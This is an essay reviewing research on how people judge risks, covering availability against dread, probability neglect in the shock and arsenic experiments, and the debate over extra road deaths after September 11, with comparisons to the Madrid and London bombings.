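People who can remember cases of a risk may not need feelings to judge it quickly. Tversky and Kahneman proposed in the 1970s that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and called this the availability heuristic. Someone might estimate the risk of a heart attack in middle age by thinking of acquaintances who have had one. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, found that recall of this kind was one of the two best predictors of which risk in a pair people thought was deadlier.

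Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012), in *How Do People Judge Risks*, tested recall directly against affect. They showed 33 students at the University of Basel every pair of 24 cancers and asked which of the two killed more people in Switzerland each year. The students also reported how many people they knew who had died of each cancer, and rated each on the characteristics that make up the dread factor. Students who relied on recall should have chosen the cancer that had killed more of their family, friends and acquaintances, while those who relied on affect should have chosen the one they dreaded more.

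In the pairs where both methods gave an answer, recall matched 74% of the students' choices and dread matched 54%, barely better than chance. Dread mattered more when the researchers asked the students to imagine that each cancer killed one person a year and to say how much the government should spend to prevent that death. Recall and dread then did about equally well (60% and 62%). The typical student thought the government should spend 35,000 Swiss francs to prevent a death from leukaemia and about 11,000 to prevent one from gall bladder cancer.

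A second study, with 85 students and 41 causes of death from lightning to heart disease, gave similar results. Recall was better than dread at predicting which cause people thought killed more (82% against 77%), and the difference was again statistically significant. When people judged which cause carried the higher *risk* of dying, recall and dread were practically tied, at 79% and 77%. People seem to estimate the number of deaths by thinking of cases, but to consult their feelings as well when they judge risk.

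Across all 41 causes of death, Pachur and colleagues found no sign that cases students remembered from news, novels and films mattered once they had allowed for dread and for deaths among people the students knew. This is hard to reconcile with the close match that Combs and Slovic found between newspaper coverage and estimated deaths. Pachur and colleagues accept that publicity may have had some effect. Their students could remember many murders from the media and no deaths from asthma, and gave the two causes the same typical estimate, although asthma kills more than twice as many people in Switzerland.

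The two ways of judging risk also differed in accuracy. Of two cancers, the one that had killed more of a student's acquaintances was the more common killer a little over 70% of the time, while the one the student dreaded more was the more common killer just under half the time. In the wider list, the more dreaded risk was the more common killer 77% of the time. A feeling can therefore provide information about large differences in danger, such as that between heart disease and fireworks, but none about smaller ones, such as that between two cancers.

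Most students knew nobody who had died of most of these things, so recall gave an answer for only a quarter of the cancer pairs and under a third of the pairs in the second study. When it gave none, dread predicted the students' choices better than chance (61% among the cancers and 65% in the wider list). About a third of the students in the second study fitted a model in which they thought of cases first and turned to dread only if that failed. Another third fitted a model that combined the two from the start.

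The recall account is therefore a strong rival for common dangers but a weak one for dangers without victims. It also does little to explain the inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit, because remembering who has died of something doesn't explain why a text about safety should make a technology seem more beneficial. Nobody can recall an acquaintance who died in an AI catastrophe, so people who judge its probability are in the same position as the students who remembered no cases and relied on dread instead. However, Pachur and colleagues measured recall and dread without manipulating them, so their results can't establish what caused the choices. Efendic and colleagues cite a later experiment that manipulated both, in which recall had the stronger influence.

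### Sad news and unrelated dangers

Finucane and colleagues, and the two teams that followed up their work, asked people how risky something was, and the answers can reflect severity as well as likelihood. Pachur and colleagues asked which cause killed more people, but they did not change how anyone felt. Johnson and Tversky's 1983 study helps to fill this gap, because reading sad newspaper stories raised people's estimates of how often causes of death unrelated to the stories occurred.

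This is hard to explain as a response to evidence. Reading about one death might reasonably remind someone that such deaths happen, but it provides no information about floods. In a later study by Keller and colleagues, people who saw photographs of houses in flooded areas rated the risk higher, but those photographs were at least relevant to floods. Recall may still play a part, since sad readers may find it easier to remember other sad events. Finucane and colleagues similarly suggested that availability might itself work partly through feelings.

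Findings on the effect of mood are mixed. Västfjäll and colleagues found that a bad mood strengthened the inverse relation between risk and benefit. In the American half of Efendic and colleagues' sample, the relation was slightly stronger among people who felt good. The two findings may not be directly comparable, because Efendic and colleagues did not try to alter anyone's mood and few of their participants felt bad. Still, we can't assume that a sad or anxious person always relies more on feelings than a cheerful one.

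### When worry and the estimate share a cause

If one feeling can produce both a person's worry and the probability they state, the two are not separate pieces of evidence. Suppose a man says he is very worried about a new technology, and that he would be three times as likely to say this if it were dangerous as if it were safe. His worry then has a likelihood ratio of 3, so someone who had put the chance of danger at 1% should raise it to about 3%.

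The man adds that he thinks a disaster is likely. If he worked this out independently of his worry, and his estimate also had a likelihood ratio of 3, the two together would have a ratio of 9 and the chance of danger would rise to about 8%. But if he based the estimate on the feeling that made him worry, his worry would have led him to the same estimate whether or not the technology was dangerous, so the estimate has a ratio of 1 and the chance should stay at about 3%. Most real cases probably lie between these two, since the second rating followed the first only loosely in the Oregon experiment.

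The feeling behind both judgments may still be a response to real danger. An engineer might dread a particular reactor because she has read its inspection reports, and both her worry and her estimate would then reflect what is in them. A neighbour might dread the same reactor because of a film. The two could give identical survey answers, so we would need to know what caused their dread to decide whose answers to trust.

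A person's benefit rating can help show whether their risk rating comes from a general dislike of the technology. Such dislike should raise the risk rating and lower the benefit rating, so it is a poor explanation for someone who considers a technology both very dangerous and very useful. It could explain the ratings of someone who considers it dangerous and useless, though that person may be right on both counts, as with cigarettes. This check is useful for AI, where ratings of risk and benefit also tend to move in opposite directions.

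In all these experiments, people had to estimate the odds themselves, which may be why they relied on their feelings. To test whether feelings still dominate when people know the odds, experimenters can state the probability of a harm and then vary it.

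## Electric shocks and arsenic: when the odds stop mattering

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, told people the odds of various outcomes and measured how much the odds mattered to them. They expected odds to matter less for "affect-rich" outcomes, which arouse strong feelings, than for "affect-poor" ones. A painful shock is affect-rich, while losing a little money is affect-poor. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, named this pattern probability neglect and argued that people feeling intense emotion concentrate on how bad an outcome would be and pay little attention to how likely it is.

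Probability neglect can be complete or partial. Under complete neglect, a person responds to a 1% chance of harm exactly as they would to a 99% chance. Under partial neglect, they respond only a little more strongly to the 99% chance. Sunstein claimed only partial neglect, and accepted that large differences in probability often affect what people do. Worry can still give some information about the odds if neglect is partial, but not if it is complete.

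### A kiss at 1%

In the kiss experiment, 40 people imagined choosing between a kiss from their favourite film star and $50 in cash. The kiss was chosen by 35% when they would definitely get what they chose, and by 70% when they had only a 1% chance of getting it.

The odds were the same for both options, so changing them should not have changed anyone's choice. Someone who values the kiss at $40 should prefer the $50, and should also prefer a 1% chance of $50 (worth 50 cents) to a 1% chance of the kiss (worth 40 cents). This holds even for someone who misjudges what 1% means, because the error is the same for both options. Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that the weight people give a probability depends on how much feeling the outcome arouses.

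Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated the experiment with a much larger sample of 7,218 people and did not reproduce the result. The kiss was chosen by 51% when it was certain and 47% when it had a 1% chance, a small difference in the opposite direction from the original. As of August 2026, FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, listed this as the only replication of the 2001 paper and counted it as a failure.

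Because people hope for a kiss but fear a shock, the failure does not directly contradict the findings about harm. It does weaken the general theory, though, and the shock experiment still has no large direct replication.

### What a shock should cost

In the shock experiment, participants imagined they were due to take part in a study with some chance of a bad outcome, and stated the most they would pay to get out of it. For some the bad outcome was a $20 penalty, and for others it was a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock". The chance was 1%, 99% or 100%, depending on the participant.

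| Bad outcome | Median payment to avoid a 1% chance | Median payment to avoid a 99% chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 | 18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 | 1.4 |

Someone who paid exactly the average loss would pay 20 cents to avoid a 1% chance of the penalty and $19.80 to avoid a 99% chance. The typical participant offered $1 to avoid the 1% chance, five times the average loss, so even the cash answers were less sensitive to the odds than they should have been.

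There is no correct price for avoiding a shock, because some people mind pain more than others. But the price a person sets at one probability implies a proportional price at any other. If $10 is right for avoiding a 99% chance of a shock, avoiding a certain shock is worth about $10.10 and avoiding a 1% chance is worth about 10 cents. The typical participant offered $7 to avoid the 1% chance, 70 times as much. If $7 is right for a 1% chance, people should offer $693 to avoid a 99% chance. Even if people had distorted the odds of a shock as much as they distorted the odds of losing $20, a payment of $10 at 99% would imply only about 56 cents at 1%.

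Each participant saw only one probability. Sunstein notes that people find a low probability hard to judge on its own, which might explain why the 1% group offered so much. But the people who faced the $20 penalty also saw only one probability, and their answers varied far more with the odds.

### A bent curve and a flat one

Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 prospect theory already described how people distort odds. In this theory, people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight that depends on its probability. They give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, so the weights change quickly near 0% and 100% and slowly in between.

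Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, repeat the theory's example of someone forced to play Russian roulette. Most people would pay more to remove a single bullet than to reduce four bullets to three, although both lower the chance of death by one in six. If anything, the player with four bullets should pay more, since money is less useful to someone who will probably die. Zeckhauser and Sunstein add that the emotion of a life-and-death choice may magnify the effect.

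A common formula for the weight w of a probability p is:

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how sensitive the weight is to the odds, and δ raises or lowers the whole curve. If both are 1, the weight equals the probability. In the table, δ stays at 1 and γ decreases.

| γ | Weight given to 1% | Weight given to 99% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99% | 99 |
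| 0.63 | 5% | 95% | 18 |
| 0.08 | 41% | 59% | 1.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1 |

With a γ of 0.63, a 1% chance of losing $20 is worth $1.05 and a 99% chance is worth $18.95, which closely matches the cash answers. Fitting the shock answers takes a γ of about 0.08, with a certain shock worth about $17. At a γ of 0 the curve is flat between the two ends, and a person distinguishes only between impossible, possible and certain, which is complete probability neglect.

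*Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* explains the results as a more sharply bent curve for affect-rich outcomes. Sunstein emphasised that strong emotions can make people disregard the odds. The two medians fit either a nearly flat curve or a mixture of people, some of whom ignore the odds entirely.

The answer affects how to calm an exaggerated fear. If people give a small probability too much weight, drawing less attention to it may help. If they ignore the probability, drawing more attention to it may help, for example with a picture that shows one coloured figure among a thousand grey ones.

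### Arsenic in the water

Sunstein tested the idea on arsenic in drinking water, which slightly raises the risk of cancer. American officials had recently fought over how much to allow. He asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago for the most they would pay to eliminate the risk, which he put at 1 in 1,000,000 for some students and 1 in 100,000 for others. Some students read only that the risk was of cancer, while others read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and ate away at the internal organs. Each student chose one of seven amounts: $0, $25, $50, $100, $200, $400, or $800 or more.

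In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009) reported a second run with 67 Harvard Law School students. The table gives each group's mean payment, with the median in brackets.

| School and cancer risk | Plain description | Emotional description |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 1 in 1,000,000 | $71.25 ($25) | $132.95 ($100) |
| Chicago, 1 in 100,000 | $194.44 ($100) | $241.30 ($100) |
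| Harvard, 1 in 1,000,000 | $59.21 ($25) | $211 ($200) |
| Harvard, 1 in 100,000 | $241 ($100) | $250 ($100) |

Sunstein predicted that the tenfold difference in risk would have little or no effect on what students would pay if they read the emotional description. In Chicago, their mean payment rose by 81% at the higher risk, compared with 173% for students who read the plain description. The overall effect of risk on payment was statistically significant, but the difference between the two increases was not. Sunstein called the results inconclusive, though in the direction he had predicted.

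In dollars, the increases were almost the same, at $108 for the emotional description and $123 for the plain one. The Chicago students seem to have paid roughly $50 or $60 extra to avoid a gruesome cancer at either level of risk, and more to avoid the larger risk whichever description they read. Some may reasonably have thought the gruesome cancer was a worse way to die.

The medians look more like complete neglect, since students who read the emotional description gave a median of $100 at both risks. But the only options between $25 and $200 were $50 and $100, and Sunstein warns that with so few options the medians could hide real differences.

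The Harvard answers are closer to probability neglect. With the plain description, the mean for the larger risk was about four times as high as for the smaller one. With the emotional description, the mean was only 18% higher, and the median was lower. But the two emotional groups had just 15 and 13 students, so a few unusual answers could have changed either figure a lot.

The published Chicago means imply groups of 18 to 23 students, so the two schools' results can be combined. Across all 150 students, the tenfold increase in risk raised the mean payment from about $65 to $219 with the plain description (a factor of 3.3) and from about $165 to $244 with the emotional one (a factor of 1.5).

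Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, the published version of their 2009 draft, say that willingness to pay to remove the vividly described risk "did not vary" despite the tenfold difference in probability. That is true of the Chicago medians and roughly true of the Harvard answers, but the Chicago mean nearly doubled. Together, the two runs are better evidence of reduced sensitivity to probability than of complete neglect.

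The answer options may also have exaggerated the effect of emotion. A student who would pay $133 to remove the smaller risk after reading the emotional description should pay about $1,330 to remove one ten times as large, but the highest option was "$800 or more". With the plain description, the same calculation raises $71 to $713, which fits on the scale. Because the emotional answers started higher, they had less room to rise.

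Strong emotion may not be needed to explain why even the plain answers fell far short of a tenfold increase. Sunstein describes a study by Kunreuther and colleagues in which people were willing to pay about the same for insurance against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000,000. In another study, people offered only 20% more to lower their risk of serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000, when they should have offered three times as much. Most people have no feel for such small numbers. The arsenic students were also paying to remove the risk completely, and people pay extra for that, as in the Russian roulette example.

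Sunstein and Zeckhauser also ran their own version of the shock experiment and found no significant difference between people's prices for a 1% chance of a shock and for a certain one. A footnote in their 2009 chapter describes the price as what people would pay to avoid the shock, but their 2011 summary describes it as what people would have to receive to accept it. People often demand far more to accept something unpleasant than they would pay to avoid it. A nonsignificant difference also doesn't show that the prices were the same, but the result agrees with Rottenstreich and Hsee's.

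### Missing prices

A $20 penalty is already in dollars, so valuing a 1% chance of it takes one multiplication. To value a 1% chance of a shock, a person must first decide how much they would pay to avoid a shock. Someone who finds this hard may name a sum that seems about right for a shock, whatever the odds. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov argued in 2010 that this difficulty in putting a dollar value on things, rather than emotion, might explain the results. In one of their experiments, people who priced a consumer item before valuing a chance of winning it were as sensitive to the odds as people who valued a chance of winning money.

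This is a serious challenge to the shock experiment, but consumer items don't arouse much feeling. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, tested the idea on nastier outcomes, using drug side effects that ranged from fatigue to memory loss. They asked 40 students in Basel how much extra they would pay for a drug without each side effect. The students then chose between pairs of drugs with different side effects and odds, and between pairs of monetary losses based on the amounts they had named.

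Suppose a student would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. One drug has a 15% chance of causing fever and the other a 10% chance of causing insomnia. Multiplying price by probability gives 3 francs for the fever and 2.50 for the insomnia, so the student should choose the drug that may cause insomnia. Someone who ignores the odds would follow what psychologists call the minimax rule, avoiding the worse side effect and choosing the drug that may cause fever. The student also chooses between a 15% chance of losing 20 francs and a 10% chance of losing 25, which is the same problem in money.

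Students reversed their choice between the money and drug versions of a problem 46% of the time. They chose the option with the better average outcome in 61% of the money problems but only 49% of the drug problems. Pachur and colleagues call this the affect gap. They found a similar gap when 80 students chose between chances of winning hotel extras such as a sea view, so it is not limited to unpleasant outcomes.

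The students' prices may have understated how bad the side effects were. On a scale from 1 to 10, they expected memory loss to upset them more (9.5) than losing the sum they would pay to avoid it (7.5). A student who avoided memory loss might therefore have had good reason to, because the price they had put on it was too low. Pachur and colleagues repeated the analysis with the ratings in place of the prices and found very similar results.

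In a third experiment, 96 students had to click on boxes to see each outcome and probability. In choices about money, they opened outcome and probability boxes equally often, about 5.5 times each per choice. In choices about side effects, they opened outcome boxes 4.5 times and probability boxes 4.0 times. They paid less attention to the odds of a side effect but did not ignore them, though they may have looked at a number without using it.

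### Neglect in some people

In the combined choices of all the students, prospect theory explained the side-effect choices about as well as minimax did, but only with a γ of 0.001, which makes the probability-weighting curve flat. At that value, prospect theory also describes people who ignore the odds, so the two accounts were hard to distinguish. Combined data can also hide differences between individuals.

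*How Affect Shapes Risky Choice* (Suter, Pachur and Hertwig, 2015) therefore gave 82 students 44 choices of each type, enough to fit prospect theory to each person. Half of the students also saw their own prices next to the side effects. If missing prices had caused the gap, this should have closed it.

Showing the prices had almost no effect on how often students chose the option with the better average or reversed their choices. This is good evidence against the idea that the affect gap comes only from comparing money with things. It is less conclusive about shocks, which these experiments did not include.

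The next table shows which account best fitted each student in the two studies. "Weighed the odds" means expected value in the 2014 study and prospect theory in the 2015 study.

| Study | Type of choice | Weighed the odds | Ignored the odds (minimax) | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, first experiment | Money | 60% | 5% | 35% |
| | Side effects | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| 2014, third experiment | Money | 73% | 21% | 6% |
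| | Side effects | 20% | 76% | 4% |
| 2015, prices hidden | Money | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| | Side effects | 29% | 31% | 40% |
| 2015, prices shown | Money | 92.5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| | Side effects | 32.5% | 22.5% | 45% |

The 2014 figures probably overstate how common complete neglect of probability is, because they compare it only with strict expected-value calculation. Someone who distorted the probabilities moderately could have ended up in the minimax group. When prospect theory was the alternative, under a third of students fitted minimax for side effects. For at least another 40%, neither minimax nor prospect theory predicted choices better than a coin toss.

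The average curves in the 2015 study also show reduced sensitivity to probability. With the average γ and δ of the students who saw no prices, a 1% chance of losing money gets a weight of about 15% and a 99% chance gets about 94%. For side effects, the weights are about 54% and 96%. A student with this side-effect curve would treat a 1% chance of insomnia as more than half as bad as a 99% chance, but would still consider the 99% chance worse.

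Suter and colleagues acknowledge that money and side effects differ in more than the feelings they arouse. When they compared outcomes within each category, people were less sensitive to the odds for the more upsetting outcomes. The difference was clear for money (γ of 0.23 versus 0.42) and small for side effects (0.22 versus 0.29). The more upsetting monetary losses were also much larger, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of feeling either.

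### From payments to worry

These experiments measured payments and choices, nearly all of them hypothetical. Sunstein expects people to be more sensitive to the odds in real markets, where they face the consequences and some buyers and workers know the risks. Car prices, for example, reflect how likely a serious injury is. The experiments did not measure worry, and willingness to pay can be a poor guide to it. In Weber and Hsee's study of investments, the odds affected the prices people would pay but had little effect on their worry.

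Paying a lot to avoid a 1% chance of a shock may even be a sensible response to worry. Someone who knows that waiting for a possible shock will make them nervous might pay $7 mainly to avoid the nervousness. If so, the payments suggest that people expect to be almost as nervous at 1% as at 99%. But this is an inference, because someone who was confused about how much avoiding a shock is worth could give the same answer.

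More direct evidence comes from experiments in which people waited for real shocks. In a 1975 study by Elliott, which Pachur and colleagues cite, people's hearts responded the same way whether the chance of a shock was 50% or 100%. In similar studies that Sunstein describes, people sat through a countdown, and their bodies reacted more strongly when the shock was stronger but not when it was more probable. These results concern feeling itself, but a racing heart is closer to fear than to worry, which can last for years and be about a distant danger.

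Surveys by Sandman, Weinstein and Hallman come closer to everyday worry. They compared radiation from nuclear waste, which tends to make people angry at whoever is responsible, with radiation from radon, a gas that seeps naturally into basements. People responded to the nuclear waste the same way whether the risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000,000. Even when the waste and the radon posed the same risk, people saw the waste as much more threatening and were more determined to do something about it. This outrage had about as much effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Showing people how the risk compared with normal levels reduced the effect, but only to the equivalent of a 2,000-fold difference.

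Zeckhauser and Sunstein suggest that people may want compensation for the outrage itself, which would not depend much on the odds. That would be a judgment about fairness, and someone could make it while knowing exactly how small the risk was.

In all these studies, people were told the odds, so a strong reaction did not have to come from a high estimate. This separates probability neglect from the affect heuristic and availability, which change the estimate itself. A person can believe the chance of a shock is 1% and still offer $7 to avoid it. Someone who saw only the $7 offer could hardly tell whether the odds were 1% or 99%.

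## Driving instead of flying after September 11

On September 11, 2001, terrorists crashed four hijacked airliners and killed about 3,000 people. Many Americans then avoided flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that some of them drove instead and died on the road. Unlike people in the shock and arsenic experiments, who knew the odds and faced mostly imaginary harms, travellers in the autumn of 2001 had real journeys to make, and nobody could tell them how likely another attack was.

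Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, defines a dread risk as an unlikely event that kills many people at once, which is different from the dread factor, a cluster of ratings. Preventable errors in American hospitals kill an estimated 44,000 to 98,000 people a year, but one at a time, and few people avoid hospitals even after learning this. Lack of control may partly explain why people avoid dread risks, but Gigerenzer doubts that it is the whole reason, since a passenger sitting next to a car's driver also has little control and usually feels little fear.

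His dread hypothesis is that the attacks made people afraid of flying, so they flew less, some of them drove instead, and the extra driving killed people. The evidence is weaker for each later step.

### Counting the extra deaths

Compared with a year earlier, airlines' passenger miles were 20% lower in October 2001, 17% lower in November and 12% lower in December. Gigerenzer did not measure fear directly.

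Nobody recorded how many people cancelled a flight and drove instead, so he looked at the total miles Americans drove. He expected the biggest rise on rural interstates, the motorways between cities, which carry much of the long-distance traffic. The table shows the growth in miles driven compared with the same months a year earlier.

| Period | All roads | Rural interstates |
|---|---|---|
| January to August 2001 | 0.9% | 1.0% |
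| October to December 2001 | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| January to March 2002 | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| April to September 2002 | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| October 2002 to March 2003 | 0.5% | −0.2% |

To count the extra deaths, he used the average number of fatal crashes in each month from 1996 to 2000 as his baseline. These averages ranged from about 2,500 in February to about 3,500 in August. The counts varied little from year to year, and in a typical month they stayed within about 115 crashes of the average. From January to August 2001, there were just nine more fatal crashes a month than the average.

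*Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (Gigerenzer, 2004) covered only the last three months of 2001, when road deaths exceeded the five-year average by 353, according to Bower's *9/11’s Fatal Road Toll*. The 2006 paper extended the count to a year and added the nine extra crashes a month to the baseline. That left a surplus of 317 fatal crashes from October to December 2001 and 1,188 from January to September 2002, or 1,505 in all. Each fatal crash killed 1.06 people on average, so Gigerenzer estimated 1,595 extra deaths, about six times the 256 people he counts as killed aboard the four planes.

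In late 2001, the psychologist David Myers calculated that if Americans flew 20% less and drove half of the unflown miles, about 800 more people would die in traffic over the next year. He recalled the forecast in the Los Angeles Times (2004).

The surplus averages about 125 crashes a month, only a little more than the largest deviations from the baseline in the previous five years. One such month would be weak evidence of a change, but the number was above the baseline in all twelve months, and in most of them it exceeded the highest figure for that month since 1996. Something had probably changed, but it is harder to tell whether the change was people driving instead of flying.

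### How much driving was normal?

Other researchers used different baselines and got very different estimates. Sivak and Flannagan (2004), in *Consequences for road traffic fatalities of the reduction in flying*, projected deaths for late 2001 from the trend between the first eight months of 2000 and the first eight months of 2001. They found 1,018 extra deaths in three months, almost three times as many as in Gigerenzer's first paper.

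Su, Tran and colleagues (2009), in *Driving under the influence (of stress)*, analysed the same three months and found no significant national increase in miles driven or traffic deaths. They pointed out that miles driven in a given month had grown by an average of 2.91% a year from 1970 to 2004, so growth of 2.9% in late 2001 was normal and the weak growth earlier that year was unusual.

Both baselines are defensible. The growth rate just before the attacks reflects the conditions of 2001, including a recession that ran from March to November. The long-run rate is less sensitive to one unusual year. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Estimated Impacts of September 11th on US Travel* (2006) contains a forecast of miles driven based on monthly data from January 1990 to August 2001. Actual miles driven in the 11 months between September 2001 and September 2002 did not differ significantly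 from that forecast. A second statistical model in the same report does show a small switch from planes to cars, with highway travel rising about 0.4% for every 10% drop in air travel. At that rate, a 20% drop would add 0.8%, less than half of the jump from 0.9% to 2.8% in Gigerenzer's figures.

The figures for the second year are also a problem for Gigerenzer's account. Traffic was still about 1.6% above the level it would have reached by growing 0.9% a year since the winter before the attacks. Gigerenzer takes the slowdown to 0.5% growth as a sign that the extra driving had faded, and notes that fatal crashes returned to normal at the same time. But that growth is measured from months when driving was already unusually high, so traffic should have fallen if people had stopped the extra driving. Either the extra driving continued without the extra deaths, or 0.9% was too low a baseline.

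Su and colleagues found no significant increase, but they could easily have missed a modest one because they had only nine monthly totals, from the last three months of 1999, 2000 and 2001. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer responded in 2012 by analysing the 50 states and Washington, D.C., separately. According to the summary in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019), they found that miles driven per inhabitant in late 2001 rose by a monthly average of 27.2 over the year before, compared with an average rise of 9.9 in the same months of the previous five years. The difference was statistically significant, and there had been no such jump earlier in 2001.

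### Who died, and on which roads?

Su and colleagues found more traffic deaths in one region, the Northeast, where the attacks happened. Fatal accidents involving a drug or alcohol citation also rose there. Su and colleagues suggested that people near the attacks were under more stress and drove worse. According to the Association for Psychological Science's press release *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)*, the rate of traffic deaths also rose significantly in New York State when analyzed separately.

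If stress caused the extra traffic deaths, they still resulted from the attacks, but not from people's judgments about the risk of flying. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer tested this explanation by comparing changes across states. Driving rose slightly more in states closer to New York City, and much more in states with more highway or more registered cars per inhabitant, where driving was an easier substitute for flying. Traffic deaths rose where driving rose, but not with closeness to New York. This favours extra driving over stress as the main cause outside the Northeast, though the two could have acted together.

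The fall in flying and the rise in road deaths don't show that the extra drivers would otherwise have flown. Oliver Kuss raised this objection to Gigerenzer's first paper in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, warning of the ecological fallacy, the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from totals. The people who died may not have been the people who stopped flying. Splitting the totals by state reduces this problem, but only information about the individual deaths could settle the question.

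The known details of the deaths don't fit a simple switch from flying to driving. The University of Michigan's *Roadway deaths up after 9/11 due largely to local driving* (2004), a press release about Sivak and Flannagan's study, attributes 45% of the increase to local roads. On rural interstates, people drove 4% more than expected, but deaths rose only 1% more than expected. Pedestrians and cyclists made up a disproportionate share of the extra deaths, and few of them can have been making trips they would normally have made by plane.

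A rough calculation supports this. In *Flying and Driving after the September 11 Attacks* (2003), an article in *American Scientist*, Sivak and Flannagan had already worked out the death rate on rural interstates in 2000, when 1,511 drivers died over 345 billion kilometres, or about 4.4 per billion. An extra 4% of driving for three months is about 3.5 billion kilometres, which at that rate means about 15 more drivers' deaths.

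Even if driving had replaced all the lost air travel, it would not account for all the estimated extra deaths. By the article's figures, ten major airlines flew passengers about 640 billion kilometres in an average year, so an 18% drop over three months is about 29 billion. If those passengers had driven that distance alone on rural interstates, about 125 of them would have died, roughly a third of Gigerenzer's 353 and an eighth of Sivak and Flannagan's 1,018. The true number could be somewhat higher, since 2001 was not an average year, other roads are more dangerous, and drivers also kill other people. Myers's higher forecast presumably reflects the other roads. But most of the extra deaths probably have another explanation, such as stress or more local trips by people who stayed near home.

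There is some evidence on the other side. A 2004 analysis by Baron, which Ayton and colleagues cite, found that fatal accidents rose more among out-of-state drivers than among local ones, as expected if people were making longer trips by road. But not everyone who gave up flying was afraid. New security checks made flying slower and more annoying, which could have put off people who thought it perfectly safe.

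### Madrid and London

On March 11, 2004, bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. López-Rousseau (2005), in *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk*, looked for the same effects in Spain. Spaniards took fewer trains for only about two months, and road traffic and fatal road accidents also fell.

López-Rousseau suggested that Spain had less of a car culture and that decades of terrorist attacks had made Spaniards less likely to be alarmed by one more. Gigerenzer adds that good public transport made it easy to go back to the trains. One attack in one country is not enough evidence to tell which of these factors mattered.

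London provides a partial test, because it too had lived through decades of bombings and few of its commuters drive. On July 7, 2005, bombs on three underground trains and a bus killed 52 people. Ayton and colleagues used the trend of earlier years to predict how many people would travel in each four-week period. Over the nine periods after the attacks, people made 55.6 million (7.1%) fewer underground journeys than predicted. Counts of cyclists on main roads were 10.6% higher than predicted. Both predictions had been very close to the actual figures before the attacks.

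Cycling in London was much more dangerous than taking the underground, with about 153 deaths per billion trips in 2004 compared with 9 on the underground, most of which were suicides or trespassers. In the second half of 2005, 1,604 cyclists were killed or injured, 214 (15.4%) more than the 1,390 predicted. Casualties among people in cars did not increase.

In a typical year, 16 London cyclists died and 3,452 were injured, so the 214 extra casualties would include about one death. Even if every missing underground journey had become a bicycle trip, the expected number of deaths would be between eight and nine. Fear may well have caused harm in London, but far less than the bombs did.

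The London result counts against the idea that experience of terrorism stops people from avoiding a target. It fits better with the idea that people's response to fear depends on the alternatives they have, such as a car in Nebraska or a bicycle in London. Ayton and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish that dread caused the changes, or even that any individual passenger switched to a bicycle. Reduced service doesn't explain the drop in passenger numbers, which stayed low until the following March even though the whole network was running again by early August.

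### How often would hijackings have had to happen?

Sivak and Flannagan's 2003 article compares the risks of flying and driving in the United States, which helps show whether people who avoided flying were wrong about the odds. Most fatal airline accidents happen during take-off or landing, so the risk of a flight hardly depends on its length, while the risk of a drive grows with distance.

From 1992 to 2001, 433 passengers died on the domestic flights of the ten airlines, including the 232 on the hijacked planes. The airlines operated about 54 million non-stop flights, carrying an average of 101.9 passengers each. A passenger's chance of dying was therefore 78.6 in a billion per flight, or about 1 in 13 million. At 4.4 deaths per billion kilometres, a driver reaches the same risk after 18 kilometres, or 11 miles.

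The average flight was 1,157 kilometres (719 miles) long. Over that distance, the risk of flying was about 0.11 deaths per billion miles, compared with about 7 for driving on rural interstates. Driving was therefore about 65 times as dangerous, even though rural interstates are the safest roads and the figure for flying includes the hijackings.

The same figures show how often attacks like those of September 11 would have had to happen for driving to be safer than flying. The first, third and fourth rows below apply the article's method to other rates of attack.

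| Attacks on the scale of September 11 | Chance of dying on one flight | Driving the same distance is |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 27 million | 140 times as dangerous |
| One in ten years (what happened) | 1 in 13 million | 65 times as dangerous |
| One a year | 1 in 2.2 million | 11 times as dangerous |
| One every three months | 1 in 580,000 | 3 times as dangerous |
| One a month | 1 in 200,000 | equally dangerous |

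These are averages, and a sober, careful driver runs less risk than average. Evans and colleagues had calculated that, for a low-risk driver, driving on rural interstates was safer than flying for trips shorter than 602 miles. Sivak, Weintraub and Flannagan (1991) disputed this in *Nonstop Flying Is Safer Than Driving*, because the risk of flying depends on the number of flights, not the distance. But even for a careful driver, driving would have been safer than flying only if attacks came far more often than once in ten years.

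### Was the fear a mistake about probability?

Someone who drove 700 miles in October 2001 to avoid a plane might have believed that the chance of dying on the flight was 1 in 50,000. Driving would then have been sensible, and the mistake was in the estimate. Someone else might have known that the chance was about 1 in 10 million but been too frightened to board, which is closer to probability neglect. Most people probably had no number in mind, and both 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 10 million sound small. The travel figures can't separate these cases, because all of these people drove. Paul Slovic, who worked on the hazard ratings, told Bower that relying on emotional reactions leads people to overestimate how likely especially frightening events are to recur. That is plausible here, but the researchers in these studies didn't ask travellers for their estimates.

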